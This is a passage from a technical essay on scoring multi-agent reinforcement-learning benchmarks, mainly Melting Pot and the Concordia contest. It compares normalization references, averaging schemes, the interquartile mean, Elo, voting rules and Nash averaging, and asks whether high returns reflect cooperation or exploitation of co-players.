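| Random agent to an exploiter that cooperates | 50 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.00 |
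| Random agent to an exploiter that defects | 0 | 1.63 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Theoretical minimum to maximum | 100 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Share of the best return possible with this bot | 50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.60 |

Normalizing by theoretical bounds removes little of the distortion, because the lowest possible return is even further below zero than the random agent's. Dividing by the best possible return gives the most sensible result here, with a score of 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting.

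But dividing an agent's return by the best possible return would not work across all of Melting Pot. If the bot always defects in Coins, the best possible return is about zero, and the ratio is meaningless. In a kitchen where the bots can cook alone, an idle agent would get a high score from their work. For example, if it gets 240 points and the best possible return is 300, it scores 0.8.

Subtracting a lower reference solves both problems if the reference is better than random play. An agent that never moves is a plausible candidate and needs no training. In scenario 2 of Coins it would collect nothing and never provoke the bot, so its return would be 0, and the defecting agent would also score 0. In the kitchen the lower reference would be 240, so only agents that helped the bots would score above 0. But standing still is not always neutral. Agapiou and colleagues note that a motionless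 player on the Cramped cooking map blocks access to some of the supplies.

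## Averaging across scenarios and games

The references matter again when evaluators average the normalized scores, because the distance between them determines how much each scenario counts.

### The weights hidden in the references

Suppose a benchmark has n scenarios. In each one an agent has a raw return R, and the references are L and U. The mean of its normalized scores is

S = (1/n) × [(R₁ − L₁)/(U₁ − L₁) + … + (Rₙ − Lₙ)/(Uₙ − Lₙ)]

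= (w₁R₁ + … + wₙRₙ) − (w₁L₁ + … + wₙLₙ), where each w = 1/(n(U − L)).

The first bracket is a weighted sum of raw returns, where each scenario's weight is inversely proportional to the distance between its reference scores. The second bracket contains only reference scores, so it is the same for every agent and can't affect the ranking.

Some difference in weight is intended, because it corrects for games that have larger raw scores. In the two scenarios used earlier to illustrate the formula, one extra point in the prisoner's dilemma adds as much to the average as 8.6 extra points in Territory: Rooms. That ratio is arbitrary unless the references in both games span the gap between poor and good play, in which case it is reasonable.

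King of the Hill shows how badly normalization can distort an average. In scenario 1 of the 2021 version, Leibo and colleagues recorded −990.6 for the random agent, −991.1 for the exploiter and 627.8 for V-MPO. If the random agent's score is the lower bound L and the exploiter's is the upper bound U, then U − L is −0.5, so the weight on raw scores would be negative and very large. V-MPO, by far the best agent, would get a normalized score of about −3,200, and no result elsewhere in the suite could offset that in the average.

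### The contest's normalization correction

The organizers of the 2023 contest changed these weights mid-contest, when they corrected the leaderboard to use the published-baseline rule instead of the random–exploiter rule. AIcrowd told participants that the change would act only as a "scale factor" on the overall score, and that the organizers expected no significant change in the ranking.

Changing the references does not change the order of the teams within a scenario, but it can change their order by average score. The average changes by a common scale factor only if the distance between the references grows by the same factor in every scenario. The old and new references were identical in most scenarios, so only some of the distances changed. If the exploiter and the random agent were among the baselines, those distances can only have grown, so those scenarios lost weight relative to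 the rest.

This can reverse a ranking. For example, agents A and B might earn 10 and 4 points in scenario 1, where the lower and upper references are 0 and 10. In scenario 2 they earn 20 and 50 points, and the lower reference is again 0.

| Agent | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 if U = 40 | Mean | Scenario 2 if U = 100 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.40 | 1.25 | 0.825 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

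B has the higher mean score when the upper reference in scenario 2 is 40, and A has the higher mean when it is 100, although neither agent played differently. With the upper reference in scenario 1 fixed at 10, A leads by 0.6 in that scenario. B leads by 30/U in scenario 2, where U is that scenario's upper reference, so the means are equal when U is 50. If both upper references had grown by the same factor, from 10 to 25 and from 40 to 100, the means would have been 0.30 for A and 0.33 for B, and B would still have led.

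The 2021 results contain a real example. They cover 17 scenarios with bots, from earlier versions of the contest's four games. Scenario 1 of Clean Up has to be left out because the exploiter and the random agent both collected 0.0, so the random–exploiter rule would divide by zero. In 12 of the other 16, the exploiter is the best agent and the random agent is the worst, so the two rules agree in most scenarios, as they did in the contest. The table gives the mean of the four game averages for the top four of the six algorithms.

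| Agent | Exploiter and random agent as references | Best and worst agents as references |
|---|---|---|
| OPRE | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| V-MPO, prosocial variant | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| A3C | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| V-MPO | 0.52 | 0.51 |

Changing the references in four scenarios moves the prosocial variant of V-MPO from second place to fourth. It had beaten the exploiter in all four, and the correction removed the extra score it earned for this. In scenario 6 of Clean Up, its score drops from 1.92 to 1.00. Leibo and colleagues trained each algorithm only once per game, so gaps of a few hundredths are weak evidence about which algorithm is better, but the drop to fourth place shows that such a correction can change the ranking as well as the scale of the scores.

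The contest's own ranking may still have stayed the same, as the organizers expected. It would have if the gaps between teams were large, or if the teams that lost most from the change were well ahead. The mistake also can't have directly distorted the final ranking, because the organizers used the corrected references for the whole final evaluation. At most, it misled some teams about which scenarios were worth working on.

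### How many scenarios each game has

A game's weight also depends on how many scenarios its designers made. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* lists the 22 public scenarios, including nine for Clean Up and only three for Allelopathic Harvest. An evaluator can average all 22 scores at once, which gives a *flat mean*, or average the scores within each game and then average the four results, which gives a *nested mean*.

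| Game | Public scenarios | Game's weight in a flat mean | Game's weight in a nested mean | Weight of one scenario in a nested mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 9 | 41% | 25% | 2.8% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 27% | 25% | 4.2% |
| Territory: Rooms | 4 | 18% | 25% | 6.3% |
| Allelopathic Harvest | 3 | 14% | 25% | 8.3% |

The contest used a nested mean. According to AIcrowd's contest page, a team's score in each game was the average of its scenario scores there, and its final score was the average of its four game scores. In the ten-day practice phase, a single average over all scenarios would have given the same result, because the organizers drew three scenarios from each game. In the final evaluation it would not have, because 51 scenarios can't be divided equally among four games.

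In the 2021 results, the top-ranked algorithm depends on whether the mean is flat or nested. With all 17 scenarios and the comparison rule, the prosocial variant of V-MPO has the highest flat mean, 0.56, followed by OPRE with 0.52 and A3C with 0.44. The nested means are 0.55 for OPRE, 0.53 for A3C and 0.50 for the prosocial variant. Seven of the 17 scenarios belong to Clean Up, where the prosocial variant averages 0.79 and A3C averages 0.02.

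The nested mean keeps a game from having more influence just because it has more tests, which is a good reason to prefer it. However, each test counts for more in a game with few tests. One set of Allelopathic Harvest bots has three times the weight of one set of Clean Up bots, so any oddity in the Allelopathic Harvest bots has three times the effect.

Nesting also requires deciding what counts as one game. Melting Pot 2.0 treats seven kitchen layouts of Collaborative Cooking as seven substrates, and it has 15 substrates in which players gather tokens and then play a small matrix game such as the prisoner's dilemma. Clean Up is a single substrate. A nested mean over the whole suite would therefore give cooking seven times the weight of Clean Up.

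The published rankings of algorithms also depend on such choices, and Leibo and colleagues, who call their averaging simple, note that the ranking depends on how much each scenario contributes. V-MPO came first in 2021, but it was about level with OPRE and A3C in the games that mix cooperation and conflict. Its lead came from competitive games such as King of the Hill, where it had the best return in all six scenarios and so scored 1.00 in each, while A3C averaged 0.10. V-MPO might not have come first in a suite with fewer competitive games.

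A year later the order was ACB, V-MPO, OPRE. Agapiou and colleagues think the order changed mainly because of a technical addition to ACB that keeps learning stable when rewards differ greatly in size. But they also suggest that the scenarios added since 2021 may be harder for OPRE, in which case part of its drop in rank came from the change in scenarios.

### When one game pays for another

When each game gets a quarter of the weight, games where the agents' scores are further apart still have more influence on the ranking. In the 2021 results, the six algorithms' averages run from 0.02 to 0.79 in Clean Up but only from 0.18 to 0.50 in Territory: Rooms, so even a nested mean separates them mostly by their Clean Up scores.

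The contest's published-baseline rule makes this stronger because it sets no upper limit on scores. A specialist team that scores 3.4, 1.2, 0.1 and −0.3 in the four games would beat a steady team that scores 1.0 in every game, with an average of 1.10 against 1.00. The specialist does worse than the worst baseline in one game and hardly better than it in another, but its one very high score makes up for both.

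Trivedi and colleagues found that the top two teams ranked so high because of strong results in a few games, and did very badly in others. They also used a statistical model to infer how good eight of the submissions were at each game and at a few general skills, such as defending themselves. The overall winner, a set of hand-written rules, had the lowest inferred ability of the eight in the prisoner's dilemma. A low-ranked team that was poor at nearly everything else had the highest in Allelopathic Harvest.

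The organizers suspect that the leading teams fitted their agents too closely to certain games. They add that the final scenarios may have been more like the public ones than intended, which would have helped those agents score well.

Some of the unevenness came from a simple mistake. Team rookie wanted its agents in Allelopathic Harvest to turn blue, an unpopular colour, so that they could recognize one another and avoid attacking their own side. The team mixed up the codes for red and blue and didn't notice until the last day. By its own account it did quite poorly in that game, but it still finished among the six best teams.

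Trivedi and colleagues conclude that ranking the submissions game by game would have prevented teams from winning by excelling in only a few. That is plausible, because first place in a game is worth the same whether the margin is 0.1 or 3. How well ranking works depends on how the organizers combine the four rankings. If they average the places, a team that comes first in two games and twentieth in two has an average place of 10.5. It loses to a team that is always eighth but beats one that is always eleventh, even if that team is competent in every game. Ranking also ignores the size of margins when it matters.

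### The interquartile mean

Single-agent researchers have a standard remedy for averages that depend on a few extreme scores. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues proposed it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) after re-examining results on Atari video games, where 0 usually stands for random play and 1 for an average human player. Two of the algorithms scored above 50 in one game, James Bond. A single score of 50 adds 0.9 to a mean over 55 games, nearly as much as human-level play in every game would.

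The median has the opposite fault. An algorithm could score zero in almost half of the games without lowering its median. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend the *interquartile mean*, or IQM. The evaluator pools the scores from all games and training runs, sorts them, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest.

The method is still used for the same reason. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) applies it to 26 Atari games because a few, such as Breakout and Boxing, are easy for learning agents and would inflate a plain mean.

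The IQM of the imaginary specialist's four game scores is 0.65, the average of 1.2 and 0.1 after dropping 3.4 and −0.3. The steady team still has 1.0, so it now ranks higher.

Trivedi and colleagues cite this work and report that their ranking holds under the IQM, although the teams' scores are much closer together. But they computed the IQM over episodes. Assuming they trimmed each scenario separately, they dropped a team's 20 worst and 20 best episodes out of the 80 in each scenario and averaged the other 40. Every scenario and game still counts toward the total. If the specialist scores about 3.4 in nearly every episode of its best game, trimming episodes barely changes that average, and the specialist still wins.

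The check therefore shows that the ranking did not come from a few freak episodes. It does not rule out that the ranking came from a few games, and the game-by-game results suggest that to a large extent it did. The narrower gaps also mean that part of the leaders' advantage came from their most extreme episodes. That part need not be luck, because agents that get an unusually good result in one episode out of five will do so reliably over 80 episodes, and the IQM removes most of that real advantage.

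Trimming scenarios instead would have tested the dependence on a few games more directly. But an IQM over pooled scenario scores weights all the remaining scenarios equally, so games with many scenarios regain their extra weight. In the 2021 results, this IQM puts the prosocial variant of V-MPO back in first place, with 0.58 against 0.57 for OPRE.

The interquartile mean (IQM) can also hide a complete failure, because it leaves out the lowest quarter of scores. Suppose a population collapses whenever it meets free riders, and free riders appear in a fifth of the scenarios. If those scores are the lowest, the IQM would be the same even if the collapse were ten times as bad. An outlier in Atari is often an easy game, but in Melting Pot it may be the one social situation that the agents can't handle.

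Agarwal and colleagues suggest another measure, the *optimality gap*, which suits this case better. It is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target, usually 1, and scores above the target count as a shortfall of 0. The specialist's shortfalls are 0, 0, 0.9 and 1.3, an average of 0.55, while the steady team's gap is 0. A high score in one game therefore can't offset a low score in another. However, any two teams that reach the target in every game get the same gap, even if one scores higher. The target also depends on the upper reference, so an unsuitable reference causes the same problems here.

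Multi-agent researchers have been slow to adopt these tools. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, surveyed 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning and found that about half summarized their results with a plain mean and that a third gave no measure of uncertainty. They recommend the IQM for games in which all players share one reward, so there is only one return to track, but in most Melting Pot games players do not all share one reward.

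### Episodes and confidence intervals

The contest's scores became more precise with each phase. The organizers ran four episodes of each scenario per submission in the development phase, 20 in the practice phase and 80 in the final evaluation. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, so running 80 episodes instead of four cuts it by a factor of about 4.5. With a hypothetical standard deviation of 0.4 between episodes, the standard error of a team's average score in a scenario would be 0.20 after four episodes, 0.09 after 20 and 0.04 after 80.

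Averaging over 22 scenarios reduces the error further, to about 0.05 in the development phase under these assumptions, which was still enough to reorder teams with close scores. The final evaluation counted only each team's best submission. This favoured lucky results, but only slightly, because each scenario was run for 80 episodes.

Trivedi and colleagues computed 95 percent confidence intervals for the final evaluation, found very little overlap between the teams, and concluded that their performances differed significantly. This is good evidence about how these agents compare on these 51 scenarios under this scoring method. Running more episodes would narrow the intervals, but it would not show how the teams would rank with other references, other weights or four other games. A team whose lead depends on one game can lose it when that game is removed, even if the lead was statistically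 significant.

The intervals also describe finished agents, which is enough to award a prize. But a researcher comparing training methods has to account for variation between runs, since the same method can produce a good population in one run and a poor one in another. Agarwal and colleagues do this with a *stratified bootstrap*. For each game, they randomly draw a new set of training runs from those available, keeping the set the same size and allowing repeats. They then recalculate the overall score from all the new sets. Repeating this many times produces a spread of scores, which gives the interval.

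In tests on Atari games, the bootstrap gave good intervals with ten runs per game, but intervals based on three runs were too narrow. Melting Pot 2.0 has three runs for each algorithm, and the 2021 results have only one, which leaves nothing to resample. The bootstrap also keeps the list of games fixed, so even with more runs it would not measure how much a ranking depends on which games the designers chose.

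## Rankings that need no common scale

A mean depends on the reference returns because it adds up scores from different games. An evaluator can avoid this dependence by comparing raw returns within each scenario and recording only which of two agents did better, as Elo ratings and voting methods do. Nash averaging still needs a common scale, but it calculates the scenario weights from the results instead of having the evaluator choose them.

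The methods can be compared using the invented scores below. Agent X does extremely well in one scenario, agent Y beats X in the other three, and agent Z is weak.

| Agent | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| Z | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |

### Elo ratings

The Elo system comes from chess. Every player has a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. If the ratings are r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that player 1 wins is

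p = 1 / (1 + 10^((r₂ − r₁)/400)).

Players with equal ratings each have a predicted 50 percent chance of winning, and a player with a 400-point lead has a predicted 91 percent chance. After a match, the winner gains K × (1 − p) points and the loser loses the same number, where p is the winner's predicted chance and K is usually 16 or 32. An upset therefore changes the ratings much more than an expected win does.

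Algorithms under test do not normally play each other in a Melting Pot scenario, so a "match" has to be a comparison of their scores in the same scenario. In the example, Y has six wins (three against X and three against Z), X has five (one against Y and all four against Z), and Z has one, against Y.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proved that Elo ratings settle where each player's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If all pairs have played equally often, ranking players by Elo therefore gives the same order as ranking them by total wins, which here is Y, X, Z. Y is rated 72 points above X, and X is rated 305 points above Z. The mean put X first, but Elo doesn't take into account the size of X's win in scenario 1.

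A single number per agent can't describe every matchup. These ratings predict that Y beats Z 90 percent of the time and X beats Z 85 percent of the time, but X actually always beats Z, while Y beats Z in only three of the four scenarios.

The problem is worst when the results form a cycle. Elo gives rock, paper and scissors the same rating, so it predicts that paper will beat rock half the time, although paper always wins. Balduzzi and colleagues found a cycle among the Go program Zen and two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one with a value network and one with a policy network. The value version beat the policy version in 70 percent of games, the policy version beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the value version in 60 percent. Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

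Copies of an agent also distort the ratings. Suppose a researcher adds two more copies of Z, perhaps as slightly different versions of a weak algorithm. X beats every copy in all four scenarios, so it now has 13 wins out of 16 and overtakes Y, which has 12. Neither agent has changed, and Y still beats X in three of the four scenarios. Contests that let a team enter several similar agents can have this problem.

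Leibo and colleagues reported Elo ratings beside the mean scores in the 2021 Melting Pot paper, with one rating for the competitive games and another for the rest. They rescaled the ratings so that the worst algorithm had 0 and the best had 1. This makes the chart easy to read, but a given gap no longer corresponds to a given chance of winning, which is the main advantage of Elo points.

The 2024 Concordia contest for language-model agents used Elo as its main ranking method. Smith and colleagues chose it because it is simple and widely used, and because each game's settings varied at random, which made raw scores hard to compare. They acknowledged that Elo can be unstable when agents are closely matched, and checked it against several voting methods.

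### Scenarios as voters

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, propose treating an evaluation as an election. Each scenario is a voter whose ballot lists the agents from best to worst, and a voting rule combines the ballots. In the example, scenario 1's ballot is X, Z, Y, and the other three ballots are Y, X, Z.

*Copeland's method* compares the agents in pairs. An agent gets one point for each rival it beats in a majority of scenarios and half a point for each tie. Y beats both rivals by three scenarios to one and gets two points. X beats only Z and gets one point. Z gets none.

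In *ranked pairs*, the evaluator lists the pairwise results from the largest margin of victory to the smallest and accepts each in turn, unless it would complete a cycle with results already accepted. Here X's win over Z, by four scenarios to none, comes first, followed by Y's wins over X and Z. The ranking is again Y, X, Z.

*Maximal lotteries* are based on a game in which two imaginary players each name an agent. The player whose agent wins more scenarios receives the difference in wins from the other player. Naming Y guarantees at least a draw, so a maximal lottery gives Y probability 1. To get a full ranking, Lanctot and colleagues remove the winner and repeat the procedure with the remaining agents, which puts X second and Z third.

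The methods differ in how they treat cycles. Suppose one scenario ranks three agents X, Y, Z from best to worst, a second ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Each agent then beats one rival by two scenarios to one and loses to the other by the same margin. Copeland's method gives each agent one point. In the imaginary game, a player who always names the same agent can be beaten, so the maximal lottery picks each agent with probability 1/3. When the evaluator repeats the procedure to get a ranking, agents in such a cycle share a level, and their probabilities give their relative weights within the cycle.

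None of these methods needs reference returns, so the failures described earlier don't affect them. In the King of the Hill scenario where the random–exploiter rule would give V-MPO a score of about −3,200, V-MPO would rank first in a vote based on raw returns.

The evaluator still has to decide how much each vote counts. If every scenario has one vote, games with many scenarios have more influence, just as in a flat mean. The evaluator can correct this by giving a ninth of a vote to each of Clean Up's nine public scenarios and a third of a vote to each of Allelopathic Harvest's three.

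The ranking can also depend on the voting rule. Lanctot and colleagues applied nine rules to eight learning algorithms on 54 Atari games, and all nine put the same algorithm, Rainbow, first. They then added a random agent and human scores. Humans came first under plurality voting, which counts only first places, because they had the best score in 19 games. Under Copeland's method, they came seventh out of ten.

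The researchers favour maximal lotteries because this method has two properties that no deterministic rule can combine. First, an agent that beats each rival in a majority of scenarios always wins. Second, an agent that wins on two separate sets of scenarios also wins when the sets are combined. In Melting Pot, for example, an agent that wins both the competitive games and the remaining games also wins overall.

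There is some evidence that voting can also predict results better than Elo. Lanctot and colleagues ranked human players of Diplomacy, a seven-player game of negotiation and betrayal, using about 28,000 games and tested the rankings on 3,000 others. Copeland's method predicted players' finishing order better than Elo did, but another voting rule, Borda, did worse.

The main drawback of a vote is that it doesn't count the size of a win. Y's three wins over X are by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, while X's one win over Y is by 2.1. Leaving out that size is sensible if X's score of 2.4 comes from a reference return that was far too low, but if X really collected many times as much reward in scenario 1, the vote leaves out the most important fact in the table. Votes can also amplify noise, because a lead of 0.01 that would disappear with another set of episodes counts as much as a lead of 2.

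### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues keep the size of each win but calculate the scenarios' weights from the results. Their method, *Nash averaging*, uses a game between two players. One picks an agent and wants a high score, while the other picks a scenario and wants a low one. Each may choose at random, with any probabilities. In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can do better by changing only its own probabilities. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one with maximum entropy, which spreads the probabilities as evenly as possible. An agent's rating is its average score, weighted by the scenarios' probabilities in that equilibrium.

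The example is small enough to solve by hand. The first player never picks Z, because X does better in every scenario. The second player needs a mixture of scenarios that holds down both X and Y. Scenario 1 is bad for Y, and scenario 4 is bad for X. If scenario 1 has weight w and scenario 4 has the rest, the ratings are

X: 2.4w + 0.5(1 − w)

Y: 0.3w + 0.8(1 − w)

These are equal when w is 1/8, which gives both agents 0.74 and Z 0.19. Scenarios 2 and 3 have no weight, because including them would only help the first player.

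X and Y therefore tie, and half of the scenarios have no effect on the result. Both outcomes are typical. When Lanctot and colleagues applied Nash averaging to the eight Atari algorithms, four algorithms tied for first place and only four of the 54 games had any weight. After the researchers added the random agent and the human scores, four games again had weight, but only Breakout was among the original four.

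Nash averaging also needs scores on comparable scales. With raw Atari scores, all the weight would go to a skiing game whose scores are below −10,000 for every agent. Even a reasonable change of scale can change the weights. If we rescale the example with the comparison rule, so that the worst agent in each scenario scores 0 and the best scores 1, the weight of scenario 1 rises from 1/8 to 1/3, and the remaining weight moves from scenario 4 to scenario 3. X and Y still tie under the new weights.

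The method is especially risky when a suite contains scenarios that no agent can handle. Suppose a fifth scenario is so hard that X, Y and Z all score 0. The second player would always pick it, and all three agents would tie at 0. The same scenario would lower every mean by a fifth without changing the order, and in a vote it would count as a tie. Melting Pot has had games like this. In 2021, none of the algorithms learned to cook, even with their training partners.

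Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They call Nash "a harsh master" because it adopts an adversary's view, and they note that it takes control away from the user, who may have good reasons to prefer other weights. They also say the equilibrium can jump when the data change slightly.

### Should copies of a scenario count?

The main attraction of Nash averaging is that adding exact copies of a scenario doesn't change any rating. If an evaluator adds three copies of scenario 1, the four versions split its original weight of 1/8. The other methods respond differently to copies.

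| Method | Order in the original example | With two extra copies of agent Z | With three extra copies of scenario 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | X, Y, Z | X, Y, Z | X, Y, Z |
| Elo | Y, X, Z | X, Y, Z | X, Y, Z |
| Copeland, ranked pairs and repeated maximal lotteries | Y, X, Z | Y, X, Z | X, Z, Y |
| Nash averaging | X and Y tie, then Z | X and Y tie, then Z | X and Y tie, then Z |

Ranking by the mean gives the same order here, but adding a near-duplicate task can change it. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example where three agents average 86, 85 and 84 over three tasks. Adding a slight variation of the third changes the averages to about 84, 85 and 88, so the worst agent becomes the best. They argue that redundant tasks should not affect the ranking. Otherwise, somebody has to search the benchmark for near-duplicates, and whoever chooses the tasks can favour an agent, deliberately or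 not. With a method that ignores copies, designers can include every task they have.

Lanctot and colleagues agree that copies of an agent shouldn't change the result, and they recommend voting rules that ignore them, such as maximal lotteries and ranked pairs. But they think copies of a task should be able to change it, because otherwise an evaluator has no way to mark one task as more important than another. They find that limitation too serious to accept, particularly in a method that also ignores most of the data.

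The disagreement is about whether the number of copies carries information. If an evaluator samples tasks from the situations that agents will face in use, a situation that appears ten times is probably common, and a method that counts it once discards that information. Melting Pot's designers did not choose its scenarios this way. Clean Up has two public scenarios with the same cautious bots, one with two focal players and one with five, but this doesn't show that cautious co-players are twice as common or important as free riders. There is little reason to count each copy separately in a suite like this. Evaluators can express importance more easily with explicit weights, which both a mean and a vote allow.

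Ignoring exact copies is also only a partial solution, because real duplicates are rarely exact. Suppose a new scenario is identical to scenario 4 except that Y scores 0.78 instead of 0.80. Nash averaging shifts all of scenario 4's weight to the new one because it is slightly harder, and the ratings of X and Y both fall from 0.74 to 0.72. The ratings are fairly stable, but the weights are a poor guide to which scenarios matter.

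### Deviation ratings

Nash averaging is limited to games between two players with opposite interests. Games with more players, or with partly shared interests, can have many equilibria that give different ratings, with no obvious way to choose between them. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to any number of players, and adding copies still does not change the ratings.

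They use a weaker kind of equilibrium, called a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. This is a joint plan, possibly random, that sets every player's choice so that no player expects to gain by ignoring the plan and committing to one fixed choice. The rating of a choice is the average gain from switching to it, which is never above zero. Many plans qualify, so the method picks the one that minimizes the largest gain, fixes that value, and then does the same for the remaining gains. A computer can solve this efficiently as a series of linear programs, but it is too much work by hand even for three agents and four scenarios.

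Extra players allow a game to reward the choice of tasks that separate the agents being rated. To rate language models, Marris and colleagues set up a game in which two players each pick a model and a third picks a task. Each of the first two receives its model's lead over the other model on that task. The third receives the size of the gap, whichever model is ahead. A scenario in which every agent scores 0 would give the third player nothing, whereas in Nash averaging it would decide the whole result.

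On LiveBench, a set of 18 language-model tasks, four models from 2024 tied for first place, each strong on a different task. Marris and colleagues consider such a tie reasonable because ranking specialists requires an assumption about which specialty matters more. A contest that has to name a winner would need to make that assumption openly. Unlike voting, the method uses differences between scores, so it still needs a common scale.

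### Four rankings of the Concordia contest

The Concordia contest provides real results on which to compare several ranking methods. The organizers first ranked 26 agents, including a baseline called the rational agent, on held-out scenarios. Five leading entries and the baseline then advanced to a final round, where they also played with one another. Smith and colleagues ranked the agents in both rounds by Elo, repeated maximal lotteries, Copeland's method and ranked pairs.

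They write that the same three agents took the top three places under all the methods, but their tables show that this is true only of the final, not the first round. The three voting methods gave identical orders in the final, so they share a column below.

| Agent | Elo, first round | Maximal lotteries, first round | Copeland, first round | Ranked pairs, first round | Elo, final | Voting methods, final |
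|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | 4 | 4 | 2 (tie) | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| loss_aversion_agent | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| megamind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (tie) | 6 | 4 |
| super_agent | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 (tie) | 4 | 5 |
| Rational agent | 16 | 15 (tie) | 14 (tie) | 14 | 5 | 6 |
| v2v_agent | 7 | 3 | 2 (tie) | 6 (tie) | – | – |

In the first round, the methods agreed only that megamind was first or tied for first. The agents behind it were very close, with Elo ratings of 1566, 1564 and 1562 for third, fourth and fifth place. Even the 176-point gap between first and last place corresponds to only a 73 percent chance that the first agent would beat the last. Maximal lotteries put super_agent, v2v_agent and taehun_cgcal on the same level, with probabilities of 0.43, 0.31 and 0.25. This suggests a cycle, in which case no order among the three is clearly right.

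The four methods agreed on the top three places in the final, which is good evidence that those places did not depend on the choice of method, but weaker evidence than four independent confirmations would be. Copeland's method gave the six agents 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, which means that each agent beat every agent below it in a majority of comparisons. When that happens, ranked pairs and repeated maximal lotteries must produce the same order. Only Elo could have disagreed, and it did, placing megamind last instead of fourth.

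Rankings changed more between rounds than between methods. Megamind fell from first place to the bottom half of the final under every method, and taehun_cgcal, which ranked as low as eighth in the first round, won under every method. A ranking can therefore be stable across voting rules and still depend heavily on the agents' co-players.

The agreement also doesn't show whether the best agents were the most cooperative, because all four methods start from the same scores and differ only in how they combine them. If an agent earned its high scores by taking advantage of its co-players, each method would count those scores in its favor.

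## Does a high score show cooperation or exploitation?

A high focal return can come from cooperation or exploitation. Agents exploit their co-players when they raise their own return by lowering the co-players' returns or by free-riding on their cooperation. The organizers of the 2023 contest argued for treating a high return as a sign of cooperation, but their argument depends heavily on which scenarios they chose.

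### From the definition to the score

Trivedi and colleagues based their definition on one that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed for intelligence in general, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They added other agents and a condition about welfare. In outline, their argument is:

1. Cooperative intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, in many environments and with many other agents.
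2. An agent's goal is a high return, and social welfare is the sum of all players' returns, including the bots'.
3. In every contest scenario, an agent can achieve its goal while promoting social welfare.
4. The average focal return over these scenarios therefore measures cooperative intelligence.

In symbols, let F be a training method, which takes a substrate M and produces a focal population F(M). Let S be a scenario, and let P be a probability distribution over the scenarios that matter for cooperation. Then

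CI(F) = ∫ R(F(M) | S) dP(S),

where R is the focal per-capita return. For a finite list of scenarios, the integral is a weighted average. The contest's nested mean of normalized returns is one version of it.

Social welfare does not appear in this formula. It affects the result only through P, the choice of scenarios. That would be enough if a high focal return always came with high welfare, but the two can separate. If m focal players average R and n bots average B, social welfare is w = mR + nB, and therefore

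R = (w − nB) / m.

The focal return can rise because the total rises or because the bots' share falls. To rule out the second case, premise 3 would have to be that an agent can get a high return *only* by promoting social welfare. Trivedi and colleagues say only that doing both is "possible". *Melting Pot Contest 2023*, an announcement by the Cooperative AI Foundation, a contest sponsor, makes the stronger claim that agents "must engage in cooperative behaviour" to get a high return.

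The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that systems built to be more cooperatively intelligent might also gain abilities that help them harm others. For example, an agent that can credibly promise peace may also be able to make credible threats. The organizers hoped to encourage skills that mainly help cooperation, which requires a score that rises more with those skills than with skills that help agents harm others.

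### A visitor among cooperators

One of the public scenarios shows that the stronger claim is false. In scenario 0 of the prisoner's dilemma, a single focal player joins seven bots that cooperate whatever it does. Agapiou and colleagues give the payoffs for each encounter as a matrix, in which the first row and column stand for cooperating and the second for defecting:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
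|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

If the visitor cooperates, it and the bot get 3 points each, for a total of 6. If the visitor defects, it gets 5 and the bot gets 0, for a total of 5. Defecting therefore raises the visitor's return by 2, lowers the bot's by 3 and lowers social welfare by 1.

Payoffs in the real game are slightly less extreme. The mix of tokens in a player's inventory sets how strongly it cooperates or defects, and everyone starts with one token of each kind, so nobody can do either completely. Suppose the visitor and a cooperating bot have each collected four more tokens of their chosen kind. If the visitor defects, it gets 4.03 points and the bot gets 0.69. If it cooperates, both get 2.81. Defecting therefore still raises the visitor's score while lowering social welfare, the two players' total, from 5.61 to 4.72.

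Agapiou and colleagues acknowledge that unconditional defection earns the highest possible reward in this scenario. They add that the visitor cannot know in advance that the bots will never retaliate. But seven bots collecting the same kind of token soon use up the supply, which makes it fairly obvious to the visitor that they are not defecting. The shortage also makes it hard to get a high score by cooperating.

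Normalization builds this result into the scale. It sets the exploiter's score to 1, and an exploiter that learns well in this scenario learns to defect, so a score of 1 represents successful exploitation. Suppose every player meets every other player twice and, for simplicity, players can cooperate or defect completely. The exploiter then earns 5 points in each of its 14 encounters, for a total of 70, while a visitor that always cooperates earns 42. Suppose also that the random agent has only three encounters and averages 4 points in each, because it holds about equal numbers of the two kinds of token. With the random agent's 12 points as 0 and the exploiter's 70 as 1, the cooperative visitor scores (42 − 12) / (70 − 12), or 0.52.

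### When taking advantage raises the total

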